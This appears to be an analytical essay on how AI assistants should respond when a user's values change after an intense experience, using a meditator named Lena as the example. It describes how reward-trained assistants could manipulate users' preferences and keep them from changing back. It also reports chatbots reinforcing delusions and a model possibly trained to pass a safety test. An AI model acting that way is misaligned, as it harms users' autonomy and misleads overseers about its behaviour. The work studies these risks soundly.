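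This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score. If users who took up intensive meditation later gave their assistants better ratings, training would strengthen the assistants' conversational habits that had led those users to meditate. AI systems can already change people's minds in conversation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short dialogues with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That change was welcome, but an assistant could use the same ability to make someone give up a project.

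Equanimity makes the problem worse. In an extreme case, the later Lena would give every step a 9, whatever happened in it. The assistant could fail to pay her bills, lose her messages and still score 81 points over nine steps. Real meditators do care what happens to them, but the less someone minds failures, the less reason an assistant has to avoid them. Asking Lena afterwards whether she is glad of the change wouldn't expose the problem. Martin's interviewees tended to prefer whichever state they were in, so people whom an assistant had pushed into such a state might well say they were glad.

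The scores also give the assistant a reason to stop her from changing back. Suppose the effect of the push eventually wore off and, because the project was already gone, each later step scored 0. Under real-time reward, the assistant would push her only if it expected her contentment to last for at least eight of the nine remaining steps (67 points, against 58 for seven). But once it had pushed her, it would gain 9 points for every step by which it delayed her recovery, so it would have a reason to book another retreat as soon as she began to miss her old work.

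All of this assumes a point means the same to both Lenas. Real-time and final reward compare a life that the later Lena scores with one that the earlier Lena scores, but someone who comes home from a retreat feeling that everything is fundamentally all right may simply use higher numbers. Real-time reward would no longer favour the push if her 9 was worth less than about 7.2 on her earlier scale, and final reward would no longer favour it if her 9 was worth less than 6.

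The earlier and later Lena could also exaggerate their scores. If the earlier one knew how the assistant added them up, she could rate the first step of the push at −50 instead of −5. The total would drop to 31, and the assistant would leave her alone. The later Lena could then rate each of her own steps at 20 and win again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the contest has no natural end.

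### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids comparing scores between selves. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU(θ, π) is the total score that a person in state of mind θ would expect to give if the machine followed π. Each version of the person compares the policy with inaction on her own scale, and any version can veto it. The later Lena prefers the push (90 against 20), but the earlier Lena doesn't (−5 against 60), so the assistant must not push. ParetoUD adds a way to choose among the policies that pass. It rules out any policy if another that passes would be better by one set of values and no worse by the rest.

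This still allows an assistant to influence people. If both Lenas would score the coming years higher if she slept better, the assistant can encourage her to go to bed earlier, even if being rested changes what she wants.

But the rule gives Lena a veto in every state of mind she could reach, including the bad ones. Some of the meditators Solomonova and colleagues interviewed came to believe they had to save the world. If Lena could come to believe the same thing, the rule would count the values of a deluded Lena who had never existed and might never exist. An assistant would need that Lena's approval to help her see a doctor. If her possible selves disagree enough, the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing.

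"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an assistant that already runs much of Lena's life. Suppose she has changed by herself and asks for help in leaving the project. If doing nothing means carrying out her old instructions, the earlier Lena scores leaving at 0 and the baseline at 54, so she vetoes the request and the assistant must keep working against the present Lena. If doing nothing means switching itself off, Lena would leave the project anyway, the earlier Lena would score both outcomes at 0, and the assistant could help. The inequality is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which baseline the designer chooses.

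### Pettigrew's weighted sum

A veto gives every self the same power, however unlikely or unreasonable she is. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, would instead give them votes of different weights. On this view, someone who makes a decision acts on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, much as the head of a group acts for its members. She should rate each outcome by

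U(outcome) = Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(outcome)

where Uᵢ is how highly her self at time i rates the whole outcome, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

Only the selves who exist in an outcome vote on it. If the assistant leaves Lena alone, the later Lena never exists, and the outcome scores 60 whatever the weights are. If the assistant pushes her, both Lenas exist. With a weight of w for the earlier values, the push scores −5w + 90(1 − w), or 90 − 95w. The push therefore scores higher than leaving her alone only if w is below about 0.32.

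A designer might let the later Lena vote on both outcomes, even though she would never exist if the assistant left Lena alone. Leaving Lena alone would then score 60w + 20(1 − w), and the push would win whenever w was below about 0.52. At equal weights, the push scores 42.5 under either method. Leaving Lena alone scores 60 if only actual selves vote, so it wins, but only 40 if possible selves vote too, so it loses. The designer therefore has to decide whether a Lena who will exist only if the assistant creates her gets a say in whether it should.

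The weights are also hard to settle. If Lena's self at each step counts equally, the earlier values get a weight of one-tenth, and the push wins by 80.5 to 60. But past selves belong to the person too. If each step is a year and her selves from the six project years also vote on the ten years ahead, the earlier values get 7 of 16 votes, a weight of 0.44, and the push loses with a score of about 48.

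Pettigrew offers guidance on weights but no formula. A person may give less weight to selves in whom she doesn't recognise herself, and none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe extra weight to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from. The earlier Lena went without things to build up her savings, so she has a better claim to a say over that money than over how the later Lena spends her mornings.

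Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies the idea to governments that steer people's choices. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad is a poor test, because the nudge may have changed what makes them glad. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if the person's weighted sum favours it both before and after. Suppose Lena always gives her present values three times as much weight as her values at the other time. The push scores 18.75 against 60 for the alternative beforehand, and 66.25 against 60 afterwards. She would thank the assistant afterwards, but the push fails Pettigrew's test because she would have refused it beforehand.

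However, the test can allow pushing someone into a life they don't yet want. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man rates a life without children at 12 and a life as a parent at 8, but if he adopts a child, he will rate parenthood at 128. With the same three-to-one weights, adoption scores 38 and staying childless scores 12, so a government could legitimately nudge him to adopt. The test weakens the incentive to produce contentment but doesn't remove it. If practice made the later Lena happy enough to rate every step at 26 instead of 9, the assistant could push her too.

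In another example, a man rates parenthood above childlessness both before adopting (128 against 120) and afterwards (12 against 8), but adopting would make him value either life far less. The weighted sum is higher for staying childless, 120 to 99. Under Carroll and colleagues' veto rule, an assistant could still push him to adopt, because neither version of him would object. Similarly, a meditator might come to find both work and practice empty while still slightly preferring practice. The veto rule can't protect her from that, because it doesn't account for how far her scores have fallen overall.

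Pettigrew is warier of nudging someone who hasn't decided how much weight to give her future selves. A government that nudges her may be shaping her goals as well as helping her reach them. Pettigrew considers it an abuse of power for any actor with great influence over a person's life to shape her goals in this way. An assistant that runs someone's diary, answers her messages and pays her bills has that kind of influence. Lena has probably never set any weights, so her assistant would need strong evidence of how she would set them, and six years of notes about her work would provide very little.

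The philosopher Simon Goldstein has proposed a similar sum for an AI system's own goals, so that the system would let people change them. Such a system could raise the sum by switching to goals that are easy to satisfy, and one of Goldstein's remedies is to penalise this "utility sweetening". A designer could likewise give Lena's assistant no credit for points it gains only by changing the person who awards them. That would remove its reason to push her, but it would also remove the reward for a patient teacher whose student really had come to see more clearly.

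### The same scores with a different story

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob gives 10 to each step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step in which it feeds him conspiracy theories. Once he believes them, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being fed more. Under real-time reward, which scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step, the system converts him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, a result most people would find appalling.

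The researchers then change the story but keep all the scores and probabilities the same. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people would now be inclined to side with the changed person, but a rule that works only from the scores and probabilities can't treat Diana differently from Bob.

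Lena's scores could also have more than one explanation. She might give the −5 because the assistant is wearing her down with flattery and lack of sleep, or because she has wanted for years to care less about success and finds the first month of practice as unpleasant as she expected. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete set of scores would in principle distinguish the two, since Lena would rate the change higher if she wanted it, but they doubt that any real method of learning scores would capture everything that matters. Their model also doesn't let Lena directly score a change of mind in itself, so it can't record that she wants to become calmer, but not through manipulation by a machine.

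Kanwal and Tran would judge how a person's values develop instead of how satisfied she is at each point. They want the development to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. Judging this requires information that Bob's and Diana's scores leave out. But a sudden religious conversion might not look coherent to anyone else, and the later Lena would endorse almost any process that had led to her present peace. An assistant would need evidence about how a person changed that didn't come only from the person after the change.

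### How fast the estimate should move

An assistant doesn't know Lena's values as exactly as these rules assume. It has to keep updating an estimate, and the speed at which it does so determines how much it defers to a changed person, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. The Google DeepMind researchers behind *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* use a simple rule:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

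V is a list of numbers representing what the user values at time t, M is the assistant's estimate of V, and λ is the share of the gap between them that the assistant closes at each update. The default for λ is 0.1.

If Lena's values change suddenly and then stay the same, the estimate moves 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the way to her new values after n updates, which is just over halfway after 7 updates and 90% after 22. Unlike an assistant that counts every request equally, this one gives old evidence less weight over time, so a long history doesn't outweigh recent evidence forever.

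But the estimate moves towards the values of a damaged state just as fast as towards those of a wise one. Suppose the assistant updates once a month. The young man who thought he had to save mankind kept finding personal messages in events for six months. By then, the estimate would have moved 47% of the way to his new values. Meditation-related difficulties often last one to three years, and the estimate would move 72% to 98% of the way in that time. The man on the balcony never stopped believing in the energy, so his assistant would eventually have adopted his new values completely.

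Slower updates protect people who are ill at the expense of people who have grown. To keep the estimate from moving more than halfway during a three-year episode, λ would have to be about 0.019. The assistant would then take about ten years to move 90% of the way for a person whose change was sound. Faster updates have the opposite fault. With one update a day at the default rate, the estimate would move 90% of the way in 22 days, well before a three-month retreat ended.

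Partly updating the estimate can also be worse than not updating it. An estimate halfway between the project and the monastery describes someone who half wants each, which fits Lena neither before nor after she changed. An assistant that acted on it might keep the project going with too little money to help the clinics, and still keep her out of the monastery.

In the DeepMind model, the assistant also influences the user. At each step it pulls the user's values, V, towards its estimate of them, M, by α(M − V), because people tend to adopt the views of an assistant they rely on. The default for α is also 0.1. Suppose Lena's earlier values are 0 and her later values are 1, and that the model's other influences, such as friends and surroundings, are left out. On the day she comes home, her values are at 1 and the estimate is at 0. At each step, each moves a tenth of the way towards the other,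 so both converge on 0.5. The estimate then matches her values, partly because the assistant has reversed half of her change.

If the assistant learned four times as fast, she would keep 80% of the change. So a slow learning rate is not neutral, even if the assistant's designers chose it out of caution.

The researchers' simulations show how this could go wrong for many people at once. After conditions suddenly changed, simulated users whose assistants pulled weakly on them (α = 0.1) soon adapted, while those whose assistants pulled strongly (α = 0.5) kept their outdated values. The latter also kept using their assistants heavily, because each assistant still agreed with its user.

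As a remedy, the researchers suggest weakening the pull whenever a person's values are far from those that suit her surroundings. This distance is easy to calculate in a simulation, because the programmers have specified which values suit the surroundings. Calculating it for Lena would require answering the question in dispute, because her later values suit a monastery very well and a software project badly, and she is trying to decide between the two.

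The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, and that holding on to old values could protect people when society changes for the worse. Likewise, if Lena is ill, a slow assistant may be one of the few influences drawing her back towards her old life.

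## How could an AI tell growth from damage or manipulation?

Pulling Lena back towards her old life would help her if she is ill, but it would wrong her if she has grown. To tell which is true, her assistant needs evidence about how she came to change.

In her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI could go wrong by changing people's values illegitimately or by stopping people from changing them legitimately. For Ammann, the legitimacy of a change depends on how it comes about, much as a government's legitimacy depends on how it came to power, not on whether its laws are wise. Judging a change by its result would be hard, because the changed person would judge it by her new values.

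In Ammann's main example, two people come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann asks how far each of them directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then undermined her ability to leave. Ammann finds a third case unclear, in which Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it.

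Lena's change looks mostly legitimate by this test, since she chose the retreat and could have gone home. That freedom would mean less if she was exhausted and her teachers had told her for weeks that doubt was an obstacle to progress. The test can also detect some cases of illness. Nobody manipulated the young man who thought he had to save mankind, but once he took every objection as part of the set-up, he could no longer correct his mistakes.

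The test rules out some changes that would turn out well. Ammann accepts that it would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. Ammann calls the test a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education, where adults shape children's values without giving them much say.

### Learning, drifting and choosing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask instead whether a change leaves the person better informed. They describe several ways preferences change, any of which could explain Lena's request.

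| Kind of change | What may have happened to Lena | Are her new preferences better informed? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | She found out that meditation eases her anxiety and that success doesn't | Yes |
| Reflection | She had time to realise that she never wanted to run an organisation | Yes, if she reasoned well |
| Adaptation | She stopped wanting success because the retreat offered none | Not necessarily |
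| Drift | Her interest in software had been fading for years | No |
| Choice | She practised caring less about success until she did | No |
| Transformation | She came home caring about different things | No |

Where Lena's new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, the assistant has to fall back on whether she directed the change.

A person can become better informed without directing her own change, and the reverse is also possible. A salesman who tells a customer only true things, chosen to lead her to one product, leaves her better informed but has still manipulated her. Daniel directed his own change, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would probably class it as a choice rather than as learning, since their example of a choice is practising an art form to appreciate it. Callard might object that Daniel learned to hear something in jazz that was there all along.

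### What choices alone can't show

An assistant can't easily tell from someone's choices whether a change is growth, damage or manipulation, even with plenty of data. In Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney decisions, the hypothetical patients differed in eight ways, including how many children they had, how much they drank and how long they had waited. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 answers in each session to see how much weight the participant gave each feature.

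Of 404 participants, the 147 most consistent tended to rely increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case it should follow their earlier ones. Another 153 people kept changing both their answers and how much weight they gave each feature. AI models trained to predict participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the consistent one, depending on the method.

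The researchers conclude that choices don't reveal why people change and that future systems should also ask for reasons. Their study lasted two weeks at most and provides little evidence about life goals. But Lena's assistant has much less evidence, because the study's participants made 60 choices per session and people rarely give away their savings more than once.

### Asking Lena before and after

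The assistant could look for seven signs that a change is sound: the earlier self endorsed the process, the later self endorses the result, the change lasts, it survives a return to ordinary life, the person's conduct matches her words, she functions well, and people who know her think she is all right. Each sign is accurate in some cases and misleading in others.

Asking whether someone endorsed a change beforehand distinguishes Daniel, who set out to appreciate jazz, from Elsa, who never agreed to what the cult did to her. This test fails when people seek out what harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, the person had usually asked Claude to confirm those beliefs and then built on its answers. People also endorse only the changes they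 have in mind, so Lena may have agreed to become calmer without agreeing to stop caring about patients in rural clinics.

People correctly recognize some bad influence afterward. In Sharma and colleagues' data, some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". But others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some of them lost money or ended relationships as a result. Most of these people still expressed belief and no regret. Regret is therefore good evidence that a change was bad, but a lack of regret is only weak evidence that it was good.

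### Waiting

Calder and colleagues found changes in values a week after people took psychedelics or MDMA, but only one of those changes remained after four weeks. Waiting would therefore have shown that most of them were temporary. But a change can last without being an improvement, as a depression can for years. A real insight can also fade, for instance when someone realizes on retreat that she has been neglecting her daughter, but is neglecting her again by spring.

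Waiting can help the assistant rule out a passing state, but it can't separate sound change from lasting damage. Suppose the assistant starts with a 45% chance that Lena's change is sound, a 45% chance that it is a passing state, and a 10% chance that it is lasting damage, and that half of the remaining passing states fade each month. If Lena still wants the same things after six months, the chance of a passing state falls to about 1%, while the chance of sound change rises to 81% and the chance of lasting damage to 18%. However long the assistant waits, it can never be more than 82% sure that the change is sound. It would need to be 90% sure if a mistaken gift were nine times as bad as a mistaken delay.

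Another way to test a change is to see whether it lasts when the person returns to ordinary life, away from the setting that produced it. This worked for the meditator whose plan for work seemed wonderful on retreat and absurd as soon as the retreat ended. But the test fails for a man who stops drinking in a clinic and starts again among his old friends, because his relapse doesn't show that he was wrong to want to stop.

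Lena's ordinary life also puts pressure on her. Her colleagues need her, and her assistant has spent six years keeping her mornings free for them. If she goes back to the project within a week, she may have rediscovered what she cares about or just found it hard to say no. A few weeks at home without the project or a meditation group would be a fairer test.

### Watching what she does

A person's conduct can show that a claim about her values isn't true. If someone says money no longer matters to her but still argues over every restaurant bill, her assistant should doubt her. But the people who came to believe in conspiracies acted on their beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, confronting people and preparing public announcements, which showed only that they were sincere. A sincere person can also fail this test, because someone who has come to value patience may go on shouting at her children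 for years while she learns to be patient.

Poor daily functioning identifies people who need help, whatever they believe. Sharma and colleagues found users who consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first. But a new mother may sleep three hours a night, forget her bills and cry most days, and nobody would call her love for the baby a symptom. Elsa, meanwhile, could hold down a job and pay her rent on time while the cult chose her values.

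The assistant also has to judge Lena's functioning by a standard that doesn't assume she is still living her old life. She might ignore 200 emails because she is too confused to answer them, or because she has left the job they concern. Sleeping, eating and keeping appointments she still wants to keep would be fairer measures.

### Asking people who know her

Other people can notice what Lena can't. A sister might hear that she is talking much faster than usual or learn that she has hardly slept for a week. But the people close to someone can all agree and still be wrong. If a woman leaves a strict religious community, her whole family may think she has lost her mind. Elsa's friends in the cult would all say that Elsa has grown.

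Many of the people who know Lena have something to gain or lose. Her colleagues need her to run the project, and a monastery might welcome her savings. Agreement means more when it comes from people on both sides, such as a colleague who admits she seems well and a meditation teacher who thinks she should keep her money for now.

The assistant shouldn't contact any of them behind her back. That would betray her trust, and if she had begun to suspect that people were plotting against her, it would give her real evidence that they were. The assistant could ask her, ideally before she goes on retreat, whom she would trust to tell her if something were wrong.

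### Adding up the signs

Counting how many signs Lena shows would make the assistant too confident, because the signs aren't independent. A deep, steady contentment could by itself make her endorse the result, stick with it and act on it, whether or not the contentment was good for her. Suppose each sign is twice as likely if her change is sound as if it is harmful. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds that the change is sound by 2⁷, or 128. If endorsing the result, sticking with it and acting on it share one cause and so count as one sign, the factor falls to 2⁵, or 32.

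By his own account, the man on the balcony would now show most of the signs, so the assistant should look for signs that contentment wouldn't explain. Records from before the retreat may be the best of these, because they can't depend on how she feels now. If her notes show that she had wanted for years to care less about success, that is stronger evidence than any number of reports that she is glad.

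### When the assistant helped to change her

If Lena talked to the assistant every evening about whether her work was worthwhile, the assistant may be one of the causes of her change, not only an observer of it.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether chatbots can shift people's values without trying to. They had 200 American adults read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner who prefers the present one. After each dilemma, people wrote down their advice. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how much they resembled the people described in 19 short statements about values. The main score was

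personal focus = average rating of 7 personal statements − average rating of 10 social statements

The personal statements concerned values such as success, freedom and pleasure, and the social ones concerned values such as security, tradition and caring for others. (The score left out two statements that fell between groups.)

Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 people read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with these readers, people's personal focus rose by 0.31 points after talking to Gemini, 0.38 after Claude and 0.43 after ChatGPT. Everyone then worked on the third dilemma without AI, and by the end the differences had almost disappeared.

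People mainly raised their ratings of success and power, and hardly lowered their ratings of caring about others. Those who thought more highly of their chatbot showed no sign of shifting further, so Lena couldn't protect herself just by noticing which assistants she finds persuasive. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think may have caused some of the shift.

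A shift in values that fades within the hour can still matter if someone makes a permanent decision before it fades. Lena might start an evening unsure about her savings, talk with the assistant for ten minutes about what she wants from life, and tell it to send the money. The assistant would be acting on values that their conversation had temporarily strengthened.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments. Their judgments were still different two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect. People found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. An assistant that took two weeks of stability as a sign of growth would have accepted these changes.

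Exposure to an AI can also change whether people approve of it. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI. They then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support more highly than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

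This isn't necessarily manipulation. Someone who expects an AI to be cold and finds it kind has learned something, and may reasonably want more. But she would also want more if the AI had merely flattered her, so her willingness to come back doesn't show which happened.

An assistant can also shape someone by helping her stay the same. Ammann uses the philosopher Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which a simple measure, such as grades, draws attention away from what it leaves out, such as curiosity. Lena's assistant may have spent six years reporting how many clinics had signed up. If that is partly why she came to judge herself by the number, the assistant helped create the earlier values it now treats as hers. Her wish to stop counting might then be a recovery from its influence.

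### Markers of influence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues' analysis is the best evidence of how often such influence goes wrong in ordinary use. It covers one week of private conversations in December 2025, which Claude models classified so that nobody had to read them. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. In some of these, Claude assured people that they were prophets or God. The researchers found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in about one conversation in 2,100, and signs that people had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600.

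Researchers found no cases in which Claude had distorted someone's values, but their method could hardly have found any. They counted a case only if the person said in the same conversation that she regretted a change in her values and that Claude had caused it. But someone who had thoroughly absorbed Claude's values would not regret the change.

The classifier's instructions give signs for telling distorted values from legitimate development. People whose values have been distorted say the AI talked them into a view, accept its moral outlook wholesale and later reject it, or resent having relied on its judgment. People who have developed legitimately argue back, describe clarity or relief, reach a view that fits their deeper commitments, and say "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me".

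Lena would meet several markers of legitimate development, since she feels clear and relieved and calls the decision her own, but so might a person in the first days of mania. Arguing back is more informative because it shows she didn't simply accept what the assistant said, although someone with a delusion may argue too. The fit with deeper commitments would be the most useful marker, but the assistant would have to know which of Lena's commitments are deep, and her earlier and later selves might disagree about that.

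Unlike any other influence on Lena, her assistant may have kept a record of everything it said. It could check who first mentioned giving up the project, whether it praised meditation more often than work, and whether she ever disagreed. But if it changed her without anyone intending it, it may also misjudge its own part, so she could have someone else review the record. Coming home tests only the retreat's influence, because the assistant comes with her, so she could also stop discussing the decision with it for a few weeks.

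### What current assistants are told to do

Companies already have to decide how their chatbots should respond to people who may be losing touch with reality. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and describes Sharma and colleagues' rate of severe reality distortion as comparable. The numbers are close, but OpenAI counted people over a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude might mislead someone.

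Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the instructions this model received in September 2026. If someone seems to have symptoms of mania, psychosis or dissociation without realising it, Claude should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved. It can accept the person's feelings as real and suggest talking to a professional or someone they trust. It should share its concerns openly but must not diagnose anyone. Under these instructions, reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality, which should protect people whose views are merely unusual.

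OpenAI gives similar instructions in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for how models behave. The blog post *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe on an update that covers signs of delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs. Under a new section, it should also avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds that the model should respect people's real-world relationships.

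Neither company's published guidance gives much help with sudden conversion. Anthropic's instructions on wellbeing don't mention it, and OpenAI's update focused on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. If Lena said that strangers were sending her messages through the radio, a model following either company's guidance should not agree. If she calmly says she wants to give up her work and meditate, she has stated a preference, and there may be no false belief to avoid reinforcing. The guidance also mainly concerns what a chatbot should say, so it leaves open whether an assistant with access to her bank account should make the transfer.

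The published figures don't show which company's models do better. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that an October 2025 update cut the share of responses that broke OpenAI's mental health guidelines by 65% to 80%. An 80% cut could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* also questions OpenAI's reported rise from 27% to 92%, on the suspicion that the model had in effect been trained for the test.

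Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests don't measure how the models respond to delusions, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Models don't always follow their instructions, either. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a test in which a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist pretended to be patients. When one said he was invincible and could walk through traffic unharmed, the model congratulated him. When one claimed to be the next Einstein and to have discovered "Digitospirit", it offered to model related cryptocurrency investments. This example is the closest to Lena's case, because the model offered to help someone invest money based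 on a belief.

### When the signs disagree

Suppose Lena sleeps well, acts on what she says and has told the assistant for years that she wanted to care less about success. But her sister is worried, and Lena has been home for only two weeks. The assistant can't determine from these signs whether she has grown, however it weighs them, so it needs a policy that works reasonably well whether or not she has.

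Before the retreat, she could have left instructions for the assistant, for example to wait three months before making any gift of more than a tenth of her savings, but to let her spend her time as she likes. Unlike most bipolar patients' directives, these instructions would depend only on the size of the gift and the date, so the assistant wouldn't have to decide whether she was ill.

Lena should be able to cancel her instructions, or her earlier self would bind her indefinitely. But if cancellation took effect immediately, she could cancel them on the one evening when she needed them. It could instead take effect after the same three months. She would have chosen the delay herself and could still change course, which fits Ammann's test well.

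If she left no instructions, the assistant could ask her again later. It should ask on more than one ordinary day, since the people in Keswani and colleagues' study sometimes changed their answers within days for no clear reason. It should keep the questions brief, because another long conversation about her values might shift them again. It should also ask both whether she wants to give the money away and why. Her reasons might keep changing even if her answer stays the same, and the assistant would miss this if it asked only for the answer.

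Meanwhile, it could help with everything that she could later undo and delay only what she couldn't.

| Lena's request | Could she undo it? | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find places to meditate | Yes | Do it now |
| Stop keeping her mornings free for the project | Yes | Do it now |
| Spend three months at a monastery | Mostly, if she takes leave instead of resigning | Arrange the leave now |
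| Hand the project to a colleague | With difficulty | Arrange a trial period first |
| Give away her savings | No | Send a small part now and the rest after a delay |

This lets her start living by her new values immediately, and she would also learn from the trial period and the leave what each life is like with her new mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer some support, since they say a good assistant can put a person's values ahead of her immediate requests. But that doesn't settle whose values the assistant should follow when the earlier and later Lena disagree.

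The line between what she can and can't undo isn't always clear, because delay can also have permanent effects. If a friend needs the money for an operation this month, the assistant can't avoid irreversible harm by waiting and has to compare what she could lose either way. The delay should also end on a fixed date, whatever the assistant thinks by then. Otherwise it might never send the money, since waiting alone might never make it 90% sure that her change is sound.

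Lena could fairly call this paternalistic. She has the capacity to decide, the money is hers, and she may resent having to justify her generosity to software. The assistant can reply that it is only declining to act, and that she can go to the bank herself. That reply works only if she can, so an assistant that holds her passwords must give them back when she asks.

The delay is easier to defend if it applies to every large, irreversible payment, whatever the reason. The earlier Lena would then have had to wait just as long before putting all her savings into the project. If the assistant delays only the later Lena's gifts, it is favouring her old values while claiming to be cautious.

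An even-handed delay still makes many people wait in order to protect a few. Suppose it inconveniences each of 100 people by 1 point and prevents 30 points of regret for each person who decides against the gift in time. If five people do, the delay prevents 150 points of regret and causes 100 points of inconvenience. If only two do, it prevents 60 points and does more harm than good. Nobody knows how many people coming home from long retreats would change their minds in time.

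If Lena never agreed to wait, shows no sign of illness and still insists after hearing the assistant's concerns, the assistant has little justification for holding the money for three months. It could reasonably ask her to wait a few days, which should be long enough for the effect of a single ordinary conversation to fade, and use that time to help her work out how much to keep for herself.

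## Should one person's transformed values count for other people?

A few days' delay protects Lena's savings, but it doesn't protect other people who use the same AI model. If she tells her assistant that peace is worth more than achievement, and the company trains its next model partly on conversations like hers, her new view could affect how that model talks to a stranger who hopes for a promotion. Even if Lena is well and her view is right for her, it could be wrong for the stranger.

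### A report from a ten-day retreat

Stefan Torges (2026), in *Notes on equanimity from the inside*, describes a calm, or equanimity, deeper than any he had known, which came over him halfway through his second ten-day retreat. He posted the essay in May on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. He found equanimity clearly preferable to the joy and bliss he had already felt on the retreat. His back hurt, and that was somehow all right. At one point his mind produced images of all his friends dying horribly, and he watched them without distress.

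Bliss had made him want more of it, but equanimity brought no urge to spread it and no sense of loss when it ended. In that state he also felt that nothing needed to change, so ranking states of the world as better or worse no longer made much sense to him. Afterwards he still wanted other beings to be free from suffering and wanted to work towards that, but the project felt "less tight" than before.

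Torges trusts his description of how the state felt. He also gives it significant weight as evidence about what is valuable, because he thinks it is hard to be confused about whether an experience is good. But he doesn't know what to make of his changed attitude to improving the world, and writes that "one person's growth is another one's value drift." Craving may distort everyday consciousness, or attachments may be part of what makes people human.

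If his friends really died as they did in the images, most of the harm would fall on them, and his calm wouldn't reduce it. His report is good evidence that a mind can face terrible news without distress, but it is hardly any evidence that the news isn't terrible.

Torges's loss of urgency may not be part of equanimity. *Zen and Rationality*, a series of posts by a Zen practitioner, calls indifference the "near enemy" of equanimity, a fault easily mistaken for it. A commenter on *Notes on equanimity from the inside* says equanimous people can still intensely want to relieve the suffering of all beings, citing Dzogchen, a Tibetan practice that brings equanimity into daily life. Torges was also warm, well fed and relaxed at the time, with nobody nearby who needed his help.

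### The view that only craving is bad

Of the theories Torges knows, tranquilism is the closest to what he experienced. *Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) defines it as the view that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. Hedonism, by contrast, counts pleasure as good and unpleasant experience as bad, so more pleasure can always improve things.

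| Moment | On hedonism | On tranquilism |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss, with no wish for anything else | Very good | Perfect |
| Quiet contentment | Good, but much less so | Perfect |
| Bliss, with a nagging need for it to go on | Good on balance | Flawed |
| Pain that the person doesn't mind | Depends on whether it is still unpleasant | Perfect |
| Dreamless sleep | Usually counted as neutral | As good as any experience |

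Gloor separates cravings from goals. A student can have the goal of earning a degree even while she is asleep, but she has a craving only when she feels a need for her present experience to be different. She also doesn't have to get what she craves for the problem to go away. If she is longing for the beach and a conversation with a colleague makes her forget it, the problem is gone.

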